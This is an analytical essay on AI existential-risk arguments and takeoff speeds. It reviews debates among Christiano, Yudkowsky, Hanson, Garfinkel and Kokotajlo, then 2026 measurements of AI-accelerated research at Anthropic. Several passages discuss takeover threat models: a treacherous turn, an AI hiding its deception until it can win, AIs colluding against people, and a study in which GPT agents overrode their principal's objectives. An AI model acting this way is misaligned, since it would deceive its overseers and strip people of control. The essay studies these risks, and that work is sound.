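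The two sides differed much more about probability. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He noted that if things will probably go well, the most likely failures are near misses, in which people got much of the problem right, whereas complete failures are most likely if things will probably go badly. Yudkowsky in 2008 was describing complete failures, in which an AI's makers had the wrong idea of its goals from the start. Christiano described an equally severe outcome but considered it a good deal less likely than Yudkowsky had, which counts against the replacement account.

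The advice also changed. Yudkowsky had concentrated on making the first powerful AI safe. Christiano told Shulman that his story required people to have access to well-behaved AI that could defend them from badly behaved AI, but did not require every company to avoid building the latter. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander argued that a single project that gets there first can do everything right without lobbying a government, while a slow takeoff requires many governments and companies to act. The slower the takeoff someone expects, he argued, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more about being able to steer policy. Christiano would probably have agreed only in part, since he thought that precautions could be very expensive without a good technical solution, and that a country that held back alone would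 fall behind.

### Hanson and the clever servant

Hanson replied the same spring in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He had heard many people say that they worried less about foom but had new worries that were just as serious, and he took Christiano's as an example. Hanson had earlier argued that Yudkowsky's fear did not fit what economists know about growth, and he now argued that Christiano's did not fit what they know about agents, the people someone pays to act on their behalf.

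An employer, or principal, cannot see everything an agent knows and does. The agent can therefore earn something extra, which economists call an agency rent, and the principal gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the activity. If the principal loses 10 when an agent produces 100, the principal might lose 20 when an agent produces 200, but would still go from 90 to 180. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow faster than the gains, and for an apocalypse, very much faster. Economists have found many things that make agents troublesome, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate easily, but they have not found that cleverness does, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson asked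 readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old choosing people to manage the estate. It's far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer candidates. He added that even an unusually severe problem would not justify trying to solve it so long before anyone knew the details.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano, who replied that his argument did not require enormous rents. Ordinary rents would make AIs collectively rich, giving people a powerful new competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. People might also care about their *share* of influence over the future, which would shrink even if they grew richer. If an agent saves up wages, buys a gun and later shoots the employer, the employer suffers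 a great loss that is not an agency rent and that models of agency do not try to predict.

This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original post. Carlier and Davidson acknowledged that Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that the measures people rely on would "come apart" and that people would get richer only for a while. They also reported a doubt from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who observed that since the industrial revolution societies have pursued more and more measurable targets, with increasing effort, and life has kept getting better. If people become steadily richer, almost all of the harm has to come from later conflict or from losing their share of influence, and the first part of Christiano's argument is less frightening by itself.

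Hanson's example of the child is also a poor guide to the economic research, because economists rarely study a principal who is less rational than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did. The usual model also assumes that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so it leaves out the danger that an AI might find one nobody had thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which an employer unknowingly rewards an agent for killing everyone, and that economists may have neglected such models because the result is so immediate. This point supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument more than Christiano's, because in their story the disaster happens while the AI is carrying out its task, and the loss to the principal would be enormous.

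Hanson replied that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered greatly. He also said that he had never called the research strong evidence against Christiano, only that those who think AI is a radically different case should have to argue for it. That is a fair demand, but the absence of a result about clever agents and weak principals is weak evidence if hardly anyone has looked for one.

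Later researchers have applied the same economics to actual AI systems. In a 2023 experiment, Phelps and Ranson found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. One of them described the experiment in a comment on Hanson's post. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own, as a standard agency problem that economists had already defined under other names. Both papers support Hanson's choice of framework, but neither establishes whether people lose more as their agents become more capable. In the shopping experiment, the more capable GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training than GPT-3.5 did.

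The size of the rents still matters to Christiano, who told Carlier and Davidson that AIs would get rich from rents. Hanson agreed, and compared AIs to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. Rents should rise with harder tasks and poorer monitoring and fall with competition, which might be fierce among AIs because anyone can copy a program. If rents stayed close to zero, the owners would keep nearly all the money and AIs could not buy their way to power. AIs could still gain power without savings if governments automated their armies and police.

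## Which steps survive when the premise is removed

Christiano built his argument to work without a fast takeoff. Whether Bostrom's older argument also works without one depends on its logic, not on which came first. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (May 2019) identifies three elements in *Superintelligence*: misalignment as the source of the danger, a discontinuous jump in one system's abilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. In Adamczewski's reading, Bostrom needs the jump to show that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that it would probably make a treacherous turn, and that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error.

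Jumps and speed are different, and a step may depend on only one of them. It depends on a jump if it fails whenever slightly weaker AIs come first, and on speed if it fails whenever people have plenty of time to respond. Tom Davidson's forecast, which Scott Alexander discusses in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, has speed without a jump. Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

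Written out as separate steps, the older argument looks roughly like this:

| Step | Does it need a jump? | Does it need speed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build AI far more capable than themselves | No | No |
| 2. Such an AI could have almost any goal | No | No |
| 3. Almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power | No | No |
| 4. Its makers fail to give it the goal they intended | No | No, but speed leaves them less time to get it right |
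| 5. It behaves well until it is strong enough to win | Yes, unless it judges its own strength well | No |
| 6. People learn too little from weaker AIs | Yes, unless they can't fix the faults they find | Speed can take the place of a jump |
| 7. It gains a decisive strategic advantage | No | Yes, unless its lead is very long |
| 8. Its goals settle everyone's future | No, once it has the advantage | No, once it has the advantage |

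### Goals and power

Philosophers often state the argument for AI risk without mentioning speed. In 2021 Müller and Cannon reduced it to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control. The second, called the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They objected that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine needs general intelligence to take control from people, but the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. This objection doesn't depend on how long takeoff lasts, and neither does Häggström's reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument survives a careful analysis of these concepts.

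Philosophers have also attacked the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. The thesis doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but it could still be false. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Omohundro's chess-playing robot may have some reason to avoid being switched off without having enough reason to disempower humanity.

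An argument can also drop the premise of speed without replacing the explanation it provided. The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has four steps: people build AIs that pursue goals, they don't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, the AIs are competent enough to gain power, and so AIs control the future and direct it against human interests. None of these steps requires a sudden jump in capability or a particular date. But they leave unexplained why people never work out how to choose the goals. In the older fast-takeoff argument, the reason was that people run out of time. A slow-takeoff version needs a different reason, and most of the disagreement about the slow-takeoff case is over whether it has a good one.

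### Two gaps

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher summarizing Adamczewski's post for a newsletter, distinguished two gaps beneath it. The first is between one AI and the others. An AI must be far ahead of the rest to take over, because otherwise they would be strong enough to stop it. The second is between AIs as a group and people, and a large gap there is enough for people to lose their influence, whichever AI leads.

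The speed of progress affects the gap between rival AI projects differently from the gap between AIs and people. In a simple model, one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and AI capability doubles every d years, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(0.5/d). This is 1.09 if capability doubles every four years, 1.41 if it doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week. If people's capability stays fixed and AI capability doubles every four years, then twenty years after AIs match people they are 32 times as capable, although the leading AI is still only 9% ahead of its rival. Slow progress keeps the rivals close together, but it only delays the point at which they are all far more capable than people.

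Every curve in this model is a smooth exponential, so the leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage without a jump if its lead is long compared with the doubling time. If a tenfold advantage were decisive (an invented threshold), the leader would have to be about 3.3 doublings ahead, which is 13 years at one doubling every four years but 23 days at one doubling a week. A jump would also produce the advantage, by packing many doublings into a moment. The exact figures mean little, because nobody has a unit of capability that gives "ten times" a clear meaning, and armies, laws and factories don't improve at the same rate as software.

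Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and one of the main critics of the older argument, said in 2020 that a world full of badly misaligned AIs would be in danger even if none of them dominated. He was rejecting the assumption, made by many who drop the fast-takeoff premise, that rival AIs would keep one another in check. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a written question-and-answer, he compared this to endangered gorillas counting on warring human communities to balance each other out. He thought smooth progress helped mainly by giving people warnings and chances to learn from mistakes. Kasirzadeh later named the two routes to existential risk in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), calling a sudden takeover "decisive" and a gradual erosion "accumulative".

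### A modest lead in a slow takeoff

In August 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI was like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He restated the argument, and withdrew part of it, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* in January 2021. He suggested that for much of history a thirty-year technological lead was probably not enough to take over the world, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. If the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a slow takeoff. This fits the simple model, in which the lead needed for any given advantage is proportional to the doubling time.

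Kokotajlo added that leads of this length are fairly common today, and that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years. The leader could hoard its discoveries, lobby for regulations that keep others out, and attract talent and money because everyone knew it was ahead. He thought nobody had managed this during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to work and an entire economy to steal from. In a slow takeoff they would have a few years, and most of the secrets would be inside one company.

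Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone starts to work ten times faster, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in ideas grows only slightly and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

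This changes the conclusion from the simple model, in which the lead stays at six months however fast progress becomes. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, a leader that was 1.41 times as capable as its rival when capability doubled every year is still only 1.41 times as capable when capability doubles every week. Faster progress then gives the leader a decisive advantage only if it makes much of that progress in secret, so the question returns to the 2008 dispute about locality.

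Kokotajlo told a reader that his revised argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, because a widely distributed takeoff creates a strong automatic force against any single winner. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He thought the company might take over the government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", rather than by fighting the United States, after AIs it had built or bought had taken over the company itself. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

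One reader suggested that research might speed up much more than leaks and spying, which depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough. He had begun by defending the idea of a gap between the leader and its rivals, but by then he was more worried about the gap between AIs and people. He thought the most plausible disaster was a version of the sudden failure in *What failure looks like*, in which powerful AIs decide it is time to join together against people.

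### Whether people would get a warning

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk given in London, Garfinkel (2018) questioned the older argument partly because it did not resemble machine learning. In his example of its standard scenario, a factory owner finds a superintelligent AI on the doorstep, writes "maximize paperclip production" on a slip of paper and puts it into a slot. The AI then turns all the world's resources into paperclips. It has all its abilities before it has a goal, so no one can correct its first mistake. Machine learning developers roughly reverse this order. They start by giving the system feedback on its behaviour, and it becomes capable as it learns. Garfinkel also pointed out that machines already learn behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter. He saw no clear reason why the subtlety of human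 preferences should be fatal.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with Garfinkel about these doubts, and the question-and-answer session followed it. There he described a house-cleaning robot whose designers reward it only for removing dust. He said they would notice it doing absurd things long before it learned to take over the world, and probably before it could work a door knob. A disaster would require that a promising-looking training method produce murderous systems and that nobody notice anything seriously wrong with the method beforehand, and he was sceptical of both conditions.

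A reader called Elliot raised the treacherous turn again, objecting that a system might seem aligned throughout training and turn out not to be only once it was extremely powerful. He added that people could not train it in any situation like being the most powerful agent on Earth. Garfinkel answered that if progress is continuous, no single training run is decisive, because developers carry out countless runs over many years and produce systems of intermediate ability for many purposes. If training tends to produce deceptive systems, he expected some of these intermediate systems to try to deceive people and fail. He acknowledged that this expectation was closely tied to his belief in continuous progress, and that the risk would presumably be higher if progress were not continuous.

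For people to catch such an attempt, some AI must be willing to deceive them and misjudge its chances. Gradual progress makes this likely, though not certain, because many systems will exist and their judgement won't always keep pace with their other abilities. But an AI that knows it can hide only most of what it is doing has good reason to wait, as Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021. Speed matters once an attempt has been caught, because a warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. Developers may be able to change their methods if the first clumsy deception comes five years before the first successful one, but if the gap is only a week, they may not even have agreed on what the first one meant.

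Garfinkel also argued that the risk of accidents could be low even if alignment were very hard, because the risk depends on whether people who couldn't make a safe system would unwittingly make a deadly one. For example, if nobody knew how to build a house-cleaning robot that behaved acceptably, people might simply go without one.

Shah had already given a reason to doubt this in his opinion on Adamczewski's post. He was not satisfied with the answer that people would fix misalignment early, while the systems were weak. Even if everyone could see the problem, it might be hard to fix, and the system could still be useful if it was "aligned enough" for its present abilities. People would then have reason to keep using a faulty system and to make it more capable, and the fault would matter more with each improvement. Trial and error could therefore fail without a jump. This argument requires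 that faults be tolerable at first and become serious only later, so it is strongest where the harm is slow to appear or falls on somebody other than the owner.

Shah expected people to cope. He admitted that this was mostly a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems, and that nobody had a concrete account of why this problem wouldn't arise or how people would solve it. Another reader of the same post was fairly confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but increasingly unsure about faster ones. This reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement over each. In this scenario, some countries ban the research while others speed it up because they think cleverer systems will help with alignment. Everyone has plenty of warning, but the accidents get bigger until one of them is an existential catastrophe.

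The absence of a jump may help in at least one way, even when there is very little time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* considers methods in which less capable AIs supervise more capable ones. A jump would probably defeat these methods, because the supervisor from before the jump would be far less capable than the system after it. If capability rises quickly but continuously, each generation can supervise one only slightly more capable than itself, and the whole sequence might take very little time. This still depends on the first supervisor being trustworthy and on small errors not accumulating from one generation to the next.

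### Were the old claims wrong or only incomplete?

Sammy Martin, who wrote that post, replied to Garfinkel in 2020 that the older writers had taken sound abstract claims and applied them too literally. He thought the orthogonality thesis was correct, but it says only that a highly intelligent AI *could* have a terrible goal, and one also needs to know whether a particular way of building AI tends to produce such goals. Similarly, instrumental convergence concerns most possible goals, while developers choose from a small and unusual selection of them. (Elliot had pointed out that an AI that refuses to seek power is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so competition might undo the developers' choice.)

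Martin said much the same about the intelligence explosion. An AI better than people at everything relevant, including AI research, could improve itself, so progress must be very fast by the time such an AI exists. Nothing follows from this about how progress speeds up before then. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that the argument implies a jump only with the added premise that self-improvement goes suddenly from impossible to possible, which Christiano had denied. Someone can therefore believe both that progress will be gradual and that a superhuman AI placed in the world of 2020, with no other AIs around, would have set off an intelligence explosion. Martin saw the later arguments as filling in the details of an early and rather vague picture.

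Garfinkel agreed with him about goals and power. He said he had never thought either thesis was false as people usually state it, only that the two come nowhere near establishing a high risk, though many presentations had treated them as nearly enough. But he did not think the same defence worked for speed. The older argument predicted growth that was sudden, extreme and confined to one place. If such growth is unlikely, the argument had a mistaken premise and was not just incomplete.

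Garfinkel seems to be right about the texts of 2008, since Yudkowsky gave specific reasons for expecting a threshold. Martin notes that Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the usual reason for expecting smooth progress, which is that slightly worse versions come first. But Martin is right that the newer arguments didn't have to start from nothing. Garfinkel thought the older and newer arguments shared a core, which is that people won't be able to stop AIs that are more powerful than them and have different goals, and that small but important differences in goals might be hard to rule out. He wasn't sure that anyone could turn this into a rigorous argument.

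### How much of the conclusion is left

Even someone who keeps most of the steps should change how strongly they believe the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives catastrophe a 50% chance if there is a jump and a 5% chance if there isn't. If they think a jump is 60% likely, the overall risk is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%, or 32%. If they later decide a jump is only 20% likely, the risk falls by more than half, to 14%. They had both arguments from the start and have only changed the weight they give each, so they haven't replaced one with the other.

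A reader of Adamczewski's post had the impression that a large portion of the people moved by the older argument had always considered a jump less than 50% likely, perhaps even very unlikely, but worth preparing for anyway. The reader thought this described many people better than Adamczewski's categories did. People with this view would not have to give up much if the premise turned out to be false.

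For anyone who rules out a jump completely, only the second figure, the 5%, matters. In 2019 there was little to base it on. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and Shah described them as spread over a few blog posts. Some concerned people misusing AI, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value, rather than misalignment. Adamczewski thought that none of these depended crucially on a discontinuity, but that the harm would rarely be existential. Shah found it unclear why they applied to AI in particular and not to any important technology. One reader noticed that some of the newer arguments also involved sudden growth, since countries race hardest when they *expect* a sudden gain to reward whoever moves first.

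The case for acting early is also weaker if takeoff is slow. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the Industrial Revolution turn out well for people today, and thought the answer was probably not very much. A technology can change everything without giving anyone at the beginning much control over the result. But if the first powerful AI overtakes the whole world, whoever influences its design has enormous influence over the future. Elliot raised this with Garfinkel in 2020, suggesting that the comparison with 1780 holds only to the extent that takeoff is slow, and Garfinkel agreed. He gave the spread of farming as an even clearer case of people being unable to control the outcome. There is some evidence that many people preferred hunting and gathering, but a group that refused to farm would lose influence to groups that did.

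So without the jump, someone might think the danger nearly as great but see less point in working on it decades ahead. Garfinkel still considered the work a high priority, partly because so few people were doing it, probably fewer than a hundred in 2018. In 2020 he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1% to 1%, which he thought was more than enough to justify a lot of concern.

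## Was the fast-takeoff premise refuted?

Garfinkel's complaint assumes only that the fast-takeoff premise was mistaken. The replacement account also requires that somebody exposed the mistake before people changed their reasons. For Christiano, who was already writing as a gradualist in 2014, that means before that year, and for most of the others it means before about 2018. The premise combined three claims that could fail separately: that AI ability would jump far above its earlier trend, that this would happen inside one obscure project, and that progress would become very fast once AI did AI research. Nobody had refuted any of them by 2018. Since then, the claim about an obscure project has failed and the claim about a jump has lost support, but the claim about AI research has gained a good deal of support.

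### What people knew by 2018

One way to judge a predicted jump is to ask how often technologies have jumped in the past. AI Impacts was studying this in 2018 but published its main results only in 2020, so those results can't explain why anyone changed their mind before then. Katja Grace and her colleagues collected likely examples of sudden progress and tracked a measurable quantity for each, such as the size of the largest ship or the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. They then calculated how many years each new record would have taken to reach at the earlier rate of progress.

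The researchers found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that was far larger than any before it. About a third of the 38 trends contained at least one of the large jumps, but this is at best an upper limit for technology in general, since the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. Someone who knew nothing else about AI should therefore have thought a large jump unlikely, which was roughly Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky thought he had other relevant knowledge about AI.

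In October 2017, four months before Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky argued that the latest evidence counted against Hanson. DeepMind's new program, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson had expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program played better without any of it. Hanson answered that a simple design for one board game is little evidence of how many parts a generally capable machine would need. He was probably right, and Go is also unusually convenient for AI, because a computer can play millions of games and always knows who won. AlphaGo Zero also didn't redesign itself, and DeepMind published the method, so the program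 has little bearing on self-improvement or secret projects. Still, Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a fast takeoff, thought at the time that recent events supported his view. No event had forced anyone to give up the premise, so anyone who did in those years was persuaded by an argument.

### The exchange of 2021

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look smooth in hindsight to someone who knew what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its makers get a paper into a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A smooth curve on one measure therefore does not rule out a jump on the measures people care about.

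Yudkowsky and Christiano also cited different precedents. Yudkowsky observed that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging somebody else's failed aeroplane. Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and computers, which had improved gradually. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, thought such comparisons could support almost any conclusion, and illustrated this with a deliberately forced one. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and people correspond to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so on this timetable takeoff would be fast even by Christiano's definition.

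Yudkowsky admitted in the exchange that deep learning had scaled up and generalized earlier than in the picture he had argued for. He had expected powerful AI to need deep insights into architecture. But GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, which learned to play many games, were fairly simple systems that had acquired broad, shallow abilities from huge amounts of training. He thought neither was as deeply general as a chimpanzee, though each was better than a chimpanzee at a wide range of tasks.

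This admission supports both sides. If a simple general method can do so much, the accumulated content that Hanson emphasized matters even less than Yudkowsky said in 2008, so Yudkowsky's mistake was to stay too close to Hanson's view. But the admission also means that useful, partly general AI existed years before anyone had a system that could take over the world. Christiano had predicted this, whereas the weaker systems hardly mattered in Yudkowsky's earlier view.

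Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed about enough to bet on. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable should favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence alone. But the result only shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, which can happen without a sudden jump.

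### How the odds moved after 2021

Tom Davidson's forecast of a quick takeoff without a jump came from a model he published in 2023. In it, an AI's ability depends on the amount of computing used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. As AI does more of the design of chips and algorithms, both improve faster, which makes AI capable of still more of that work. All of these quantities change smoothly. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from a fifth of human work to all of it, but he gave roughly a one in four chance that this would take less than a year.

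Christiano, the most prominent gradualist, revised his odds at about the same time. In an online comment that seems to date from early 2023, he recalled giving a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his economic definition, and said he would now give it 40% to 50%. Almost all of that probability was on takeoffs close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability for a near-instant jump had kept falling and was below 10%.

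The philosopher David Thorstad took the opposite view of self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that the slowest part of the research will hold back the rest, and that ability tends to rise much more slowly than the resources put into it. His best-known example is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

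A simple calculation shows how quickly research would have to get harder to prevent an explosion. Suppose that doubling AI's ability also doubles the research it can do, and that each doubling needs k times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones fit into the next three years. If k is 3, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows. Thorstad's argument therefore requires k to be above 2, but his own example suggests a much lower figure. Transistor density doubled about twenty times while the required effort grew eighteenfold, so each doubling needed only about 15% more effort than the last. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because an AI with twice the ability may not do twice the research if it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

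### Steep progress without a jump

By late 2026, people could use measurements of AI progress instead of analogies with ships and chimpanzees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours they take a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, this length doubled about every four months, so it grew about eightfold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

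Progress has also accelerated recently on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on another measure, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

None of this comes close to a jump by the AI Impacts standard. If a company's models improve at 1.9 times their earlier rate for a year, they end the year about eleven months ahead of the old trend. The ten large jumps in past technologies each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. People also used and paid for many intermediate products between the systems that could barely write a paragraph and those that can do a day's programming. So far, Christiano's first premise, that slightly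 worse versions come first, has held up well.

Smooth progress so far doesn't guarantee smooth progress in the future, though, and METR's tests suggest where a missing ingredient might be. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Earlier that month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, he, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on everything else.

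A sceptic can take this gap as a sign that automated research will stall. Someone who still expects a jump can answer that good judgement may be the last ingredient, as Bostrom suggested in 2014, and that adding it to a system that can already do everything else will cause a sudden jump in capability. The test results fit both readings, because the models would have poor judgement today in either case. It would help to know whether the models' judgement is improving gradually or not at all.

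### Rivals close behind

The claim about an obscure project has held up worst. The companies that might build a world-dominating AI are among the most closely watched in the world. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of the country's output. A project on that scale is hard to hide. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance might come from a better idea and need little hardware. Nobody can rule this out, but the progress of the last decade has depended heavily on expensive hardware.

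It is less clear whether one company could still pull far ahead of the others. Much of the evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The technology writer Ramez Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. On any of these explanations, there is little sign that one company is pulling far ahead.

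But outsiders can see less than they could a few years ago. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything it had released. The company also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

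In the 2008 argument about locality, Yudkowsky thought that AIs of different designs could hardly use one another's improvements. Anthropic protects its discoveries, evidently because it believes its competitors could use them. Hanson had listed leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, and Christiano now worries about them for another reason. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he warns that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety, somebody would probably steal the system or the techniques behind it. If he is right, a single winner is less likely, and a leader is less likely to have time to be careful.

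### AI research done by AI

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Mowshowitz quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, scores on the company's combined benchmark index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

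METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On a simple reading, if the speed of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was very unsure of the share and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check its reasoning because most of it is missing from the public version. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, so AI's share remains uncertain.

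Employees believed that AI helped them much more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model judged themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, most of that gain did not reach the finished models, perhaps because people still had to wait for experiments or decide what to try next. They also probably overestimated, since the polls were informal and they had no easy way to know how long the work would have taken without AI. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

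People were still directing the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, and were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

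In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam considers these records from inside companies a better guide than benchmarks. He calculates that AI reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled programmers who may be new to the subject, while a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This is the strongest evidence against an imminent explosion. But it does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because an unreliable assistant can still save a lot of time for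 a researcher who corrects its mistakes.

Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it now looks correct. Going by METR's figure, at least one company may have reached the first of the doublings in research speed he described. The feedback loop is stronger than it was for Intel's engineers in Yudkowsky's 2008 example, but nobody has yet observed a second doubling in half the time.

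Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, roughly two years of progress in one year. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

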